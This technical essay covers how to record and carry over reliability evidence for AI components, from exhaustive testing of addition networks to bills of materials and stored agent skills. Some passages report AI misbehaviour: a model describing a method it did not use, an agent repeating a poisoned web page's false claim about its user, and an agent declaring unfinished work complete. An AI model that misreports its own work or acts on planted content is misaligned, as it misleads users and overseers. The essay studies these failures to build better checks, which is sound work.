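Testing every pair of 64-bit numbers is infeasible, so NeuralVerified chains 8-bit adders, each passing its carry to the next. If the 8-bit network is exact and the code that joins the copies is correct, the 64-bit sum must be correct too. NeuralVerified concludes from tests of the separate networks that the whole processor matches a conventional one exactly, but that conclusion also depends on the joining code being correct, which those tests don't cover.

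The five-digit adder could probably be tested in the same way. At 100,000 questions a second, running all ten billion possible questions would take about 28 hours and give the exact error rate. Testing every input is infeasible for text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ passages of just ten tokens.

An exhaustive test or a proof also holds only for the arithmetic the tester used. Somani's proof concerns exact fractions, while real processors round their results. If an operator compresses the weights or moves the component to different hardware, rounding could change an answer near the borderline, so the tester should repeat the check.

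### Whether a known mechanism justifies trust in new cases

The hospital can't try every letter, so it will have to rely on the adapter for letters unlike any in the test. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a record of past success is not enough for this kind of reliance. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. Even if the model scored 95 per cent on a diagnostic test, it may have relied partly on shortcuts that don't work for this patient. She could look at its results on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she wants to find out. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that she needs to know about something inside the model that stays the same from case to case.

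They call this *sound circuitry*, meaning internal structure that matches the relevant relationships in the subject closely enough to give correct answers over a stated range of cases. In one study they cite, researchers gave the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant patient's symptoms and asked what to check next. The model suggested visual disturbances. Its internal activity showed it had reached this answer through a representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which fitted its second most likely diagnosis.

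Queloz and Beckmann think such a finding justifies trust only for that type of case. A more general mechanism can justify trust across more types of case. For example, researchers found that the same 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, another language model, handle both ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August.

A mechanism justifies trust in a particular answer only if it is present, becomes active, receives the right information and controls the output. Queloz and Beckmann describe models that failed despite having a good mechanism. One model, trained to predict the turns of Manhattan taxis, contained an accurate street map. On trips twice as long as those in its training, it recorded the taxi's position on the map too weakly and made illegal moves. Another model contained reliable mechanisms for balancing parentheses, but unreliable ones outweighed them. When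 researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

These examples weaken the case for extending a reliability figure beyond the tested inputs. The taxi model's map was as good on long trips as on short ones, so someone who had inspected only the map would have wrongly expected the model to handle both. Somebody has to test a mechanism on a new kind of input to know how often it is in control there, and the 3/n rule applies to those tests too.

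#### Objections to relying on mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann argue against the view that only results matter and nobody needs to look inside a model. Their example is a model that classified film reviews reliably by using the names of actors. When researchers swapped in the name of an actor associated with the opposite verdict, the classification often changed. The example only partly supports their argument, since anyone could have swapped the names without opening the model. The internal analysis was still valuable because the researchers learned from it which swap to try.

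Another objection is that the largest models are too complex to reverse-engineer and have more room to memorise answers. Queloz and Beckmann respond that an investigator can study one task without reconstructing the whole model, and that larger models tend to generalise better. But they accept that a model that can form a general procedure may not have formed one, or may not use it. For an issuer, finding a mechanism in a small model is therefore only a reason to look for it in a large one.

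An answer may also be sound even when the circuit named in the record was inactive, because models often have several ways of doing the same task, as Chen and colleagues' alternative circuits showed. A sound procedure may also include a crude shortcut. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway that put the sum at roughly 92 and another that worked out that it ended in 5, then combined the results to get 95. When asked how it did this, the model described the method taught in schools. An issuer therefore shouldn't use a model's own explanation as evidence of its method.

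Knowing the mechanism is most useful for planning tests. The addition team knew that long carries were difficult and could generate as many as they wanted. If the hospital's developers learned that the adapter finds doses by looking for "mg", they would know to test letters that give doses in micrograms. The record should describe the mechanism as separate evidence, without adjusting the measured failure rate.

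### Writing the reliability entry

A useful entry gives the figure, its interval, the test distribution, the method and the tester. For the hospital's adapter, an independent tester might write:

- **Figure:** 12 of 4,000 letters (0.30 per cent) had at least one wrong or missing drug or dose.
- **Interval:** 0.16 to 0.52 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
- **Test distribution:** letters drawn at random from those that two adult wards sent between March and May 2026, with no more than one per patient. Of these, 3,920 were digital files, with 8 failures, and 80 were scans of paper letters, with 4.
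- **Method:** two pharmacists read each letter separately and compared it with the adapter's output. A third settled disagreements.
- **Tester:** a named institute that had no part in making the adapter and chose the letters after the maker had fixed the weights.

The figure has to come with a definition of failure. An adapter that gets 0.3 per cent of letters wrong might get a much smaller share of individual doses wrong, because one letter can list ten drugs. A reader can recalculate the interval from the counts, and would then notice if it was too narrow, as the intervals in the addition study were.

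The test distribution often matters more than the interval. In this example, the adapter fails on 0.2 per cent of digital letters and 5 per cent of scanned ones. At a hospital where 30 per cent of letters are scans, the expected failure rate is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 5, or about 1.6 per cent. That is five times the headline figure and well outside its interval, which covers only sampling error for the original mix of letters. The 5 per cent is also uncertain, because with 4 failures in 80 letters the true rate could be from about 1.4 to 12 per cent.

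The method determines whether an interval is needed at all, as entries for three of the components discussed above show:

| | Five-digit adder (40,000 training steps) | Quotation-mark circuit | 13-bit decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | No failures in 1,000,000 questions | No failures on 1,280 prompts | No failures on 8,192 inputs |
| 95% interval | 0 to 3.7 per million | None needed for the listed prompts | None needed |
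| Test distribution | Five-digit sums; share of long carries unresolved | A fixed list, half for each quotation mark | Every possible input |
| Method | Sampling, with causal evidence for the algorithm | Exact arithmetic on the altered circuit | Comparison with a reference |
| Tester | Quirke and colleagues, who built it | Somani, who built it | The author, who built it |

The adder's interval ends at 3.7 per million rather than 3 because it is two-sided, with 2.5 per cent of the risk at each end. The entry should specify whether its interval is one-sided or two-sided. In all three cases the maker also did the testing, so a careful user would want someone else to repeat at least part of it.

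Somani also sorts every claim under one of three headings, a practice other issuers could copy: verified, measured but not formally verified, and not claimed. Somani lists the proof of the quotation-mark circuit as verified and the model's performance on ordinary text as measured. The "not claimed" list contains correct behaviour on any other prompt and any guarantee about the whole language model. For the hospital's adapter, that list would include children's wards, handwritten letters and any base model other than the one tested.

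## Reusing, changing and combining components

The institute's entry for the drug-extraction adapter describes one file on one base model. The hospital's developers will eventually want to train the adapter further, compress it or connect it to other components, and they will need to know how much of the entry still applies. Researchers have seldom verified a component, built it into a larger model and then examined it again, but the work on the addition models did include all three steps.

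### Inserting the addition model into a larger one

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025), in *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, describe how they used an addition model to start a "mixed" model that both adds and subtracts:

1. They took an accurate addition model for six-digit numbers, with two layers and three attention heads per layer.
2. They created a slightly larger untrained model, typically with three layers and four heads per layer, and copied the addition model's weights into its first two layers and first three heads.
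3. They trained the whole model on 80 per cent subtraction and 20 per cent addition, with extra examples of rare carries and borrows.

They chose the first layers and heads because they expected the larger model to be more likely to reuse the addition circuits there. In two further experiments they restored the copied weights every 100 training steps, hoping that a frozen adder would make the finished model easier to interpret. The 2024 account gives these results:

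| Treatment of the copied weights | Models | Addition accuracy | Subtraction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied once, before training | 7 | 99.9999% in five, 99.999% in two | 99.9999% in one, 99.999% in six |
| Attention heads restored every 100 steps | 1 | 99.999% | 99.999% |
| Heads and MLP blocks restored every 100 steps | 1 | 99.99% | 99% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because both frozen models had four layers and the others had two or three. But restoring everything greatly reduced accuracy, and the team concluded that freezing left the model too little room to learn.

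This is a problem for anyone who hopes to carry a record over, because the record describes the original weights, and the models in which those weights were repeatedly restored did worse. Even the frozen parts were not quite the original adder, because their weights could change for up to 99 steps between restorations and their second layer received input from new parts of the network.

#### What happened to the copied nodes

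In a sample mixed model, the team counted which nodes each kind of question used. Half of the 96 active nodes came from the addition model.

| Questions | Active nodes | Copied | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96 | 48 | 48 |
| Addition | 61 | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 53 | 29 | 24 |

Most of the copied nodes were still used for addition, but so were 19 nodes that had not come from the adder. A record of the original circuit would therefore omit almost a third of the nodes now used for addition and list six that no longer take part.

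In a diagram of one such model, 39 of the 48 copied nodes had become polysemantic, helping with two or three kinds of question. For example, a node that once gave the last digit of a sum had also learned to give the matching digit of a difference. For the digits 7 and 4, it would supply both 1 (from 7 + 4 = 11) and 3 (from 7 − 4 = 3). Quirke and colleagues suggest that one node can do these jobs together because each job maps one of 100 possible digit pairs to one of ten digits. They think the node outputs every candidate at once, while other heads attend to the operator and the sign of the answer, and an MLP block then selects the right candidate.

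The mixed model also learned a shortcut that the adder did not need. It starts predicting the sign of the answer from the first digit of the question alone, since a first number that begins with 8 or 9 is more likely to be the larger one. The team notes that this prediction is sometimes wrong, which makes high accuracy harder to reach.

The team did not call the mixed models known-good. Six of the seven fell short of 99.9999 per cent accuracy on subtraction, and the explanation of how the model selects among the candidates is still a hypothesis.

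The adder they inserted may not have met the standard either. Only one of their six-digit addition models uses 48 nodes, which suggests that it was the parent. Its accuracy is 99.9999 per cent in the 2024 list, but the 2025 list records two failures in a million questions. That could be chance, because a model with a true failure rate of one in a million would fail at least twice in about a quarter of such tests.

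#### Models trained from scratch

The 2025 account describes the polysemantic nodes as addition features that the model reused for subtraction. The abstract of the paper's current version, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reports that such nodes also appear in mixed models trained from scratch. If a model that never contained an adder develops shared nodes, finding them in the other models doesn't show that those models reused one. Learning both operations together may be enough to produce the shared nodes.

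The node counts are somewhat better evidence of reuse. Addition used 88 per cent of the copied nodes but only 40 per cent of the new ones. However, the copied nodes occupy the first two layers, where a model might do addition anyway. To settle the question, someone would have to train a model of the same shape from scratch and count the addition nodes in the same places.

Copying an adder into a new model may still make training easier. A ten-digit mixed model trained from scratch for 75,000 steps reached 99.999 per cent on addition but only 99 per cent on subtraction. One that started from an adder reached 99.999 per cent on both after 50,000 steps, with fewer attention heads. The six-digit models showed no such advantage. The one trained from scratch reached 99.9999 per cent on both operations, and only one of the six with an inserted adder matched it. The ten-digit comparison used one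 run of each kind, with different random seeds, so the difference could be due to chance.

The experiments therefore support copying as a way to start training, but not as a way to transfer verification. A record can describe the mixed model as initialised from the adder, but should not describe it as containing the adder, because a reader would then assume that the adder's test results still apply.

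### Failure rates in a chain

Old evidence is more useful when a developer connects components without changing them. Suppose the hospital builds a chain of five modules. The first turns a letter into plain text, the adapter extracts drugs and doses, and the other three match the drug names to a database, convert the units and write the result into the patient's chart.

Let Fᵢ be the event that module i receives a correct input and gives a wrong output. The chart can be wrong only if at least one of these events occurs. For two modules,

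P(F₁ or F₂) = P(F₁) + P(F₂) − P(F₁ and F₂) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂)

Adding the remaining modules one at a time gives, for m modules with failure rates p₁ to pₘ,

P(wrong result) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ

If each of the five modules is right 99 per cent of the time, the chain fails on at most 5 per cent of letters, whether or not the failures are related. If they were independent, it would fail on about 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵), so the bound is only slightly higher. The bound is less useful for long chains. With 100 such modules it rises to 100 per cent, whereas independent failures would spoil about 63 per cent of results. The bound adds up the failure rates for every use of a module, so the same problem arises when an agent calls one module 100 times.

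The bound holds only if each module's inputs stay within its operating conditions and resemble the mix on which the tester measured its failure rate. A correct output from one module can still be unsuitable for the next. The first module might copy a dose faithfully as "0,5 mg", with a decimal comma, when the adapter's maker tested only decimal points. If qᵢ is the probability that module i receives a correct input outside its conditions, the bound becomes

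P(wrong result) ≤ (p₁ + q₁) + (p₂ + q₂) + … + (pₘ + qₘ)

If 2 per cent of letters contain decimal commas, the bound for the hospital's chain rises from 5 to 7 per cent. Without written operating conditions, the developers can't estimate q.

Uncertainty in the measured rates adds up as well. Suppose each of the five modules passed 1,000 independent tests without an error. The 3/n rule puts each failure rate below 0.3 per cent and their total below 1.5 per cent. But each limit has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so there may be a 25 per cent chance that at least one of them is wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in the total, the developers need 99 per cent confidence in each limit. That replaces 3/n with 4.6/n and raises the limit on the total to 2.3 per cent.

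### Modules that vote

Developers can also run several modules on the same input and take the majority answer. Suppose three adapters each misread 10 per cent of doses, and two wrong adapters always outvote a right one. If they fail independently, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two adapters can fail, and the second covers all three failing. Voting cuts the failure rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent. If a shared fault makes all three always fail together, the rate stays at 10 per cent.

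Most real cases probably fall somewhere between. The following table assumes that one shared fault causes part of each adapter's failures and that the rest are independent:

| Part of each adapter's failures due to a shared fault | Wrong majorities |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| One fifth | 3.9% |
| Half | 5.8% |
| All | 10.0% |

A vote can even do worse than a single adapter. The three adapters together make 0.3 errors per dose on average, and a majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, so the vote could be wrong on up to 15 per cent of doses. It reaches that rate if the adapters always fail in pairs and the pair varies between doses.

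This is another reason for a record to include the component's origin. If the hospital sees that all three adapters were trained on the same collection of letters, it shouldn't use the 2.8 per cent figure. A shared origin is only a warning that errors may overlap, though, and adapters with separate origins may still fail on the same badly written letter. To measure the overlap, the developers have to run all three on the same letters and count how often two or more fail on the same one. Issuers could help by publishing the result for every test item, since developers can't work out the overlap from three totals.

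### Following integrity through a pipeline

To use either rule, the developers need to know which components a system really contains. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, in *TAIBOM*, propose a "trusted AI bill of materials" that links signed records from one stage of development to the next, even when different organisations run the stages:

1. Each training dataset gets a signed record with its hash, source, licence and time of access. A further record groups the datasets used in one training run.
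2. The training code gets a signed record that lists its software libraries and their known security flaws.
3. A record of the trained system links the datasets and the code to the weights and configuration that training produced.
4. A record of the deployed system links the weights and configuration to the code that runs the model.

This chain passes along a statement of *integrity*, meaning that an item hasn't changed since somebody signed it. A user can start from the deployed system, recompute the hashes and work back to the original datasets. Someone who learns of a flaw in a software library can trace forward to every model whose training code used that library. Such a link is a reason to investigate a model, but many flaws in a training library would have no effect on the weights.

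Safronov and colleagues evaluated their scheme, TAIBOM, by argument. They compared it with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks: declaring training data, detecting poisoned data, detecting tampering and tracing security flaws. They favoured TAIBOM on all four. They have published a toolkit, but the comparison includes no experiment showing that the toolkit detects tampering.

Their claim about poisoned data is the weakest. If an attacker poisoned the letters before the provider signed them, the hash will still match at every later stage. The records would still help afterwards by showing which models had used those letters. For very large datasets, the team suggests signing the hashes of only a sample of the data. This weakens the check further because, as with spot checks on training, an attacker who changes only a few blocks will probably go undetected.

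The team acknowledges other limits. They write that "trusted" does not mean secure, because the scheme assumes honest data providers and sound signing keys. They leave to future work how to revoke signed statements after someone discovers a poisoned dataset or compromised script. Until they solve this, the signatures on affected models will still verify, and users will have to learn of the problem some other way.

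An integrity check also doesn't show how well a combination works. If a developer openly merges two adapters and signs every step, all the links verify even if nobody has measured the merged adapter's error rate.

### Carrying measurements through a pipeline

In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Zhao tries to carry the measurements too. The basic unit is an assertion with six parts: a property, a description, a metric, a value, evidence and a context. One example records an image classifier's robustness as 0.85 under a named attack, along with the model's hash, a test log, the network design and the dataset. Such an assertion is close to one reliability entry in an epistemic signature.

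When a developer changes or combines components, three kinds of rule produce new assertions. The first, propagation, handles a component that passes through a change. In Zhao's example, a chatbot looks up documents before it answers. Its developers merge 8,000 documents that are 95 per cent accurate with 2,000 that are 80 per cent accurate, and the rule takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

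This is correct for the collection if both figures use the same definition of accuracy and the two sets don't overlap. It doesn't give the accuracy of what users read, which would be 87.5 per cent if half of their questions led to the new documents. The assertions in the example also omit the metric and the context, so a program couldn't check whether the two figures were comparable.

Propagation can also change the type of a claim. For example, a dataset may be labelled as containing no personal information. After training, Zhao replaces this label with a score for how well the model resists attempts to extract its training data, and somebody has to attack the model to measure it. If the label were certainly correct, the dataset would have no personal information to extract, so the new test mainly guards against information that the original check missed. A developer should not simply copy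 a claim like this from a component to its product.

The second rule, aggregation, combines components that work side by side. For two voting models with robustness 0.8 and 0.6, Zhao suggests taking the minimum, 0.6, as a conservative choice. It is conservative if the system picks one of the two answers at random when the models disagree, because the system is then right 70 per cent of the time. But if the system gives no answer when they disagree, and the developers count that as a failure, it is right only when both models are. That could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent of the time, so the minimum is the best possible result. For the three voting adapters, the minimum is 90 per cent but the worst case is 85, so the minimum isn't a lower limit there either.

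The third rule, dependency, makes one claim conditional on others. The chatbot counts as truthful only if its documents are accurate and its search finds the right ones. Zhao writes this as truthfulness implying the two conditions, but the sample deployment check uses the converse and accepts the chatbot as truthful once the conditions hold. The chatbot could find an accurate document and still misreport it.

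The numbers in the walk-through also show that measuring a system's components does not replace measuring the whole system. Eight per cent of the documents are inaccurate, yet the deployed chatbot starts with an error rate of 2 per cent. Both figures could be correct, perhaps because users mostly ask about the accurate documents, but the framework has no rule for deriving one from the other.

Later in the example, the error rate reaches 5 per cent in a sample of 1,000 answers. This is above the 4 per cent threshold, so the system automatically returns to its previous version. With a sample of this size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent, so it may not have passed the threshold. The paper proposes confidence intervals as one extension. Zhao also attributes the rise to users asking about new topics, which an older version is unlikely to handle better.

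Zhao offers the chatbot as a proof of concept, with illustrative figures. Zhao doesn't test whether values computed by the rules match values measured on a combined system. The most convincing part of the framework is its treatment of updates. When a component changes, a program follows the recorded dependencies and rechecks only the claims that depend on that component, directly or indirectly. This is quick because the work grows in proportion to the number of claims and links involved. But it works only if the links are complete. If the adapter's record doesn't name its base model, a change of base model won't trigger a check.

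### What to keep, retest or void after a change

The following procedure takes the links from TAIBOM and the forward search from Zhao's framework, and leaves the new reliability figures to testing:

1. Compare the hashes of the component, its host model and its tokenizer with the record, along with the settings, and check the new system's inputs against the operating conditions. If everything matches, keep the record as it is.
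2. Otherwise, leave the old record alone, since it is still true of the old component. Start a new one that names the old component as a parent and says what changed.
3. Follow the dependencies forward from the change, and mark every claim that relies on the changed part as an assumption.
4. Void the claims that no longer refer to anything, such as a list of the nodes in a circuit after somebody has retrained the network.
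5. Retest the others, starting with the known failures and rare inputs.

In the following table, "keep" means the new record can repeat the entry, "retest" means the entry is an assumption until somebody measures it again, and "void" means the entry belongs only in the parent's record.

| Change | Keep | Retest | Void |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent's data and training history | Operating conditions, known failures, performance on the old task | The old hash, error rate, circuit description and any proof |
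| Merging | Both parents' data and training histories | Each parent's task, and inputs that involve both | Both hashes and error rates; any claim that the parents fail independently |
| Compression | Data, training history, intended use | Error rate, rare inputs, known failures | The old hash; proofs and exhaustive tests that assumed the old arithmetic |
| New base model | The adapter's own hash, data and training history | Operating conditions, known failures | The error rate, and any circuit found in the old combination |

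#### Fine-tuning

Training a component for a new skill can weaken its old one. In the insertion experiment, a fifth of the training questions were still additions, but two of the seven mixed models scored a grade lower on addition than the 99.9999 per cent that the 2024 list gives for every two-layer adder. The loss would probably be larger if the hospital's developers fine-tuned the adapter on children's letters alone, since nothing in that training would preserve its performance on adult ones. Circuit descriptions are even less likely to stay accurate after retraining. When Somani retrained a whole model around newly inserted programs, the finished model did not depend on them.

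For the retest, the developers can run the old and new versions on the same letters. Where the outputs agree, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the change in the error rate depends only on the letters where the outputs differ. The pharmacists need to read only those letters.

#### Merging

To merge two adapters, a developer can add both corrections to the base model's weights, so that a layer computes

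Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x

The makers tested Wx + B₁A₁x and Wx + B₂A₂x separately, but neither tested the combination, Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x. The second adapter leaves this layer's output unchanged on the first adapter's task only if B₂A₂x is zero for that task's inputs, and the makers had no reason to train for that. Some developers average the corrections instead, which halves the strength of each. Combining components can badly hurt performance, as when joining Mondorf and colleagues' string-swapping circuit to their string-reversing circuit cut accuracy at reversing by more than half.

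The developer has to record the parent adapters before merging them. The merged file contains only the combined weights, and nobody can work out from those alone which adapters went into it.

#### Compression

Compression stores each weight with fewer digits, which shifts every output slightly. If each possible answer's score moves by at most ε, the model's choice can change only when the gap between its two best scores was 2ε or less, because the best score might fall by ε while the next rises by ε. An issuer who records this gap for each test item shows later users which items to check first. Somani's proof that a circuit tolerates small shifts in its final values is similarly useful, provided the shifts from compression stay below the proven limit.

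Since the developers want the compressed adapter to behave exactly like the original, they can begin with letters that nobody has marked. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two differ, so

P(new version wrong) ≤ P(old version wrong) + P(outputs differ)

If the outputs match on 10,000 independently drawn letters, the 3/n rule puts the second term below 0.03 per cent. The institute's interval for the original adapter had an upper limit of 0.52 per cent, so the compressed one should fail on no more than 0.55 per cent of such letters, with at least 92.5 per cent confidence. For a component with few possible inputs, such as the 13-bit decoder, running all 8,192 again is simpler.

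#### A new base model

An adapter learns to correct a particular model. If a layer has a single weight of 2 and the task needs 3, training produces a correction of 1. If the supplier's next base model improves the weight to 2.8, the old correction gives 3.8. Both parts are sound, but together they miss the target by 0.8, while the new base model alone would miss it by 0.2.

The old error rate therefore no longer applies, even if the supplier describes the new model as better in every respect. The developers should test the new base model both with and without the adapter, since they may no longer need it. The old list of known failures is still useful as a set of test cases, but the new model may lack some of those failures and have others that nobody has looked for.

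## Records for written reasoning procedures that agents store

A change of base model affects written procedures as well as adapters. Many AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a spreadsheet program, now save written advice to reuse in later tasks. Anyone can read the text, but its effect depends on the model that reads it. The claim that a procedure works often comes from the agent that wrote it.

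### From a task to a stored lesson

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, describe a store that an agent fills as it works:

1. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions.
2. The agent attempts the task.
3. A language model reads the log of the attempt and labels it a success or a failure, without seeing the correct answer.
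4. The system extracts several lessons from the log, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. Successes produce strategies and failures produce warnings.
5. The system adds the new lessons to the store.

On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the store raised the success rates of three models from 40.5 to 48.8 per cent, from 46.7 to 53.9 and from 41.7 to 46.3. On the shopping tasks, adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised one model's success rate from 46.5 to 49.7 per cent.

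The labels are often wrong. On the shopping tasks, the judging model was right 72.7 per cent of the time. When the team simulated judges that were 70 to 90 per cent accurate, the agent's success rate hardly changed, so a store with many mislabelled lessons can still help on average. But a record describes one lesson, so the chance that its label is wrong still matters. If an agent succeeds on half its tasks and the judge errs equally often in both directions, about 27 per cent of the lessons labelled as successes come from failed attempts.

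*WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to keeping a proper record. Its agents store *skills*, which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts. Each skill has one file with the procedure and the conditions for using it, and another that links it to the problems that prompted it. A model proposes a change to one skill, and the surrounding program tests the changed skill on validation tasks, accepting it only if the score beats the best so far. The program also logs the exact change, the score and the decision, so the model doesn't record its own test results.

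These skills raised the smallest model's average score across five benchmarks from 26.2 to 38.5 per cent, and that of Gemini 3.5 Flash from 49.5 to 68.1. Much of the benefit came from the accumulated notes and log. Without them, Gemini averaged 48.7 per cent on four of the benchmarks instead of 63.7.

Even so, the validation score is not a fair measure of the skills' reliability, because the program used that score to choose them. Tang and colleagues therefore report results on separate test tasks.

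### The same text in a different model

A skill written for one model can make another perform worse. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, gave Anthropic's published spreadsheet skill to several models. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 59.0 to 67.5 per cent, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 48.0 to 39.5 per cent. Across three benchmarks and two model families, weaker models did worse with unmodified skills that had helped the strong model than with no skill in six of eight cases.

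Lan and colleagues compared the models' logs and found that the strong model inspected the workbook and checked its result, although the skill didn't spell out these steps. The weak models skipped them. When the team added the steps to the text, GPT-5.4-mini reached 51.5 per cent and GPT-5.4 improved to at least 76.5 per cent. Much like the Ariane software, the original skill had an unwritten operating condition that nobody could have found by reading the text alone.

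Moving a skill to a stronger model can also reduce that model's performance. In Tang and colleagues' tests, spreadsheet skills developed with a small Qwen model cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 50.5 to 18.1 per cent. The skills contained workarounds for the small model's weaknesses, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. However, mathematics skills from the same small model raised Gemini's score from 33.0 to 67.5 per cent.

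Other results show that skills often transfer between models, though a user can't assume they will. *SKILL-DISCO* (2026) reports that one library of skills, developed with GPT-4o and used unchanged, never lowered the success rate of any of six models on two benchmarks. In *SkillRevise* (2026), skills produced with GPT-5.5 helped all four other models tested, though the comparison used only tasks on which GPT-5.5 had succeeded. Skills revised for each model did better than the transferred ones in every case.

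How well a procedure works also depends on the task and on how the agent finds the procedure. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) found that skills for parts of a task could help with new tasks, while skills for whole tasks could make performance worse. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), moving a skill for handling PDF files from one professional role to another lowered performance by 4.8 to 7.5 percentage points. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that success rates drop substantially when agents have to pick the right skills from a set that includes distracting ones, so a figure measured with the skill already loaded doesn't show how well the agent would do if it had to choose the skill itself.

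The operating conditions recorded for a written procedure should include the exact model, the tools, the task type and how the agent selects and loads the text.

### When the agent vouches for its own procedure

Agents aren't reliably good at writing procedures for themselves. In *SkillsBench* (2026), an agent wrote skills for a task, and a fresh agent then attempted the task with them. In all three set-ups, these skills lowered the success rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with no skills, while skills curated by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8.

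Machine-written procedures aren't necessarily worse than human-written ones. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a success rate of 60.7 per cent with skills optimised by an automatic method, 56.4 with human-curated skills, 45.5 with no skills and 42.9 with skills that agents simply wrote for themselves. The record should identify who wrote a procedure, but users also need to know whether anyone tested it.

### Stored, signed, supported and true

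A sentence such as "this procedure works" can seem better supported each time an agent retrieves and summarises it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a mechanism to prevent this. It governs what an agent may assert about itself, its user and the people it deals with, including past events and what the agent can do. In the paper's example, a web page falsely states that the user likes to share data publicly. The agent adds a summary of this to the user's profile, and in a later session tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

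The mechanism separates four questions that an ordinary store runs together:

| Question | Basis for the answer | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Was the item admitted? | It belongs to the current official version of the store | Whether it is true or still valid |
| Who wrote it? | A digital signature or other authentication | Whether the author was honest, accurate or independent |
| Does evidence support it? | Its sources satisfy the operator's written policy | Whether the sources are right |
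| Is it true? | The mechanism doesn't decide this | Not applicable |

Lack of support doesn't make a claim false. If the store holds no evidence about a user's diet, the agent may say that it has no record, but not that the user has no dietary restrictions.

He and Yu represent the store as a *typed provenance graph*. Each node is a piece of evidence or a claim, and arrows lead to it from whatever it depends on. A node also has a period of validity, a list of who may see it, and a role. There are nine roles in three groups:

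- **Grounded:** observed events, such as a log from an approved program, and attributed reports, such as an authenticated message from a user.
- **Derived:** calculations, interpretations and recorded beliefs, which keep their links to the items behind them.
- **Unverified:** the model's general knowledge, unchecked retrieved text, probabilistic interpretations and hypotheses.

A new item that depends on anything unverified can't become grounded, however often the agent summarises it. When an agent stores a lesson from a run, the run's log would count as an observed event, but a judging model's verdict of "success" would count only as a probabilistic interpretation.

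The graph also prevents double counting. Two claims u and v count as independent only if each has at least one recognised original source and they share none:

Roots(u) ≠ ∅, Roots(v) ≠ ∅ and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

Three lessons extracted from one run don't corroborate one another, because they all depend on that run. If someone withdraws a source, every claim that depended on it loses its support unless another complete set of sources still supports it, much as in a truth maintenance system.

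Before the agent's draft reaches a user, a checking program splits it into claims and looks each one up. Each lookup returns "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", with a flag if the evidence conflicts, has expired or is off limits to that user. The program then releases, qualifies or blocks the claim.

#### The test on 24 cases

He and Yu wrote 24 test cases by hand. In 19 of them, releasing the agent's claim without qualification would have been unsafe, for example because a permission had expired or two records came from the same source. The other five claims were properly supported.

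| Rule | Unsafe claims released | Supported claims released |
|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever is stored or generated | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Check source labels only | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Typed provenance | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

The typed rule blocked 17 of the unsafe claims and reported the other two as conflicts. The same team wrote the rules, the cases and the expected answers, so the test checks only that the program follows its specification. The cases were structured records, so the test used no language model. The team also proves that a released answer meets the policy, but the proof assumes that the program finds every claim in the draft. That is hard to guarantee for ordinary prose, where an agent could imply that a procedure works without stating it.

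Replacing the language model leaves the accepted claims in the graph unchanged. This is right for claims about past events, which a new model doesn't alter. But "the agent can do this task" may stop being true when the model changes, so a claim about ability has to name the model.

### Right answers on the wrong grounds

An agent can also reach the right result by relying on a rule that doesn't apply. Salas (2026) tested this in *Correct Is Not Governed* with MATRIX, a program that records which rules and facts an agent's decisions depend on. In five invented office scenarios, each run three times, an agent had to find the relevant policy among drafts, expired waivers and exceptions. An ordinary retrieval system chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six it cited documents with no authority over the case. For example, it cited a research note for a proposal to use biometric data.

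One version of MATRIX made no such errors, but it looked nothing up in the three runs about a harmless change of visual theme, where the ordinary system had made three of its six errors. A second version, which always looked for a policy, cited an irrelevant exception in two runs. Its two errors are the fairer comparison with the ordinary system's six. All six came from two scenarios, so these counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but they show that counting correct outcomes can miss it. An agent could succeed 20 times using a stored procedure that has it follow a withdrawn policy, because that policy happens to agree with the current one.

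In another experiment, an agent had six obligations to meet before a company could take on a supplier, and the evidence for one was missing. The agent had reviewed its plan, but it declared the work complete in all three runs. MATRIX compared the evidence with the written requirements and sent the task back each time. In a follow-up, MATRIX kept the failed attempt in the record, asked for one retry and closed the task only after checking the new evidence.

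Salas also changed a privacy rule partway through the work. MATRIX had a record of which task depended on the rule, so it repeated three tasks over three runs, while a system without that information repeated all 18 to be safe. The experiment supplied both the dependencies and the notice of the change, which a real organisation would have to provide for itself.

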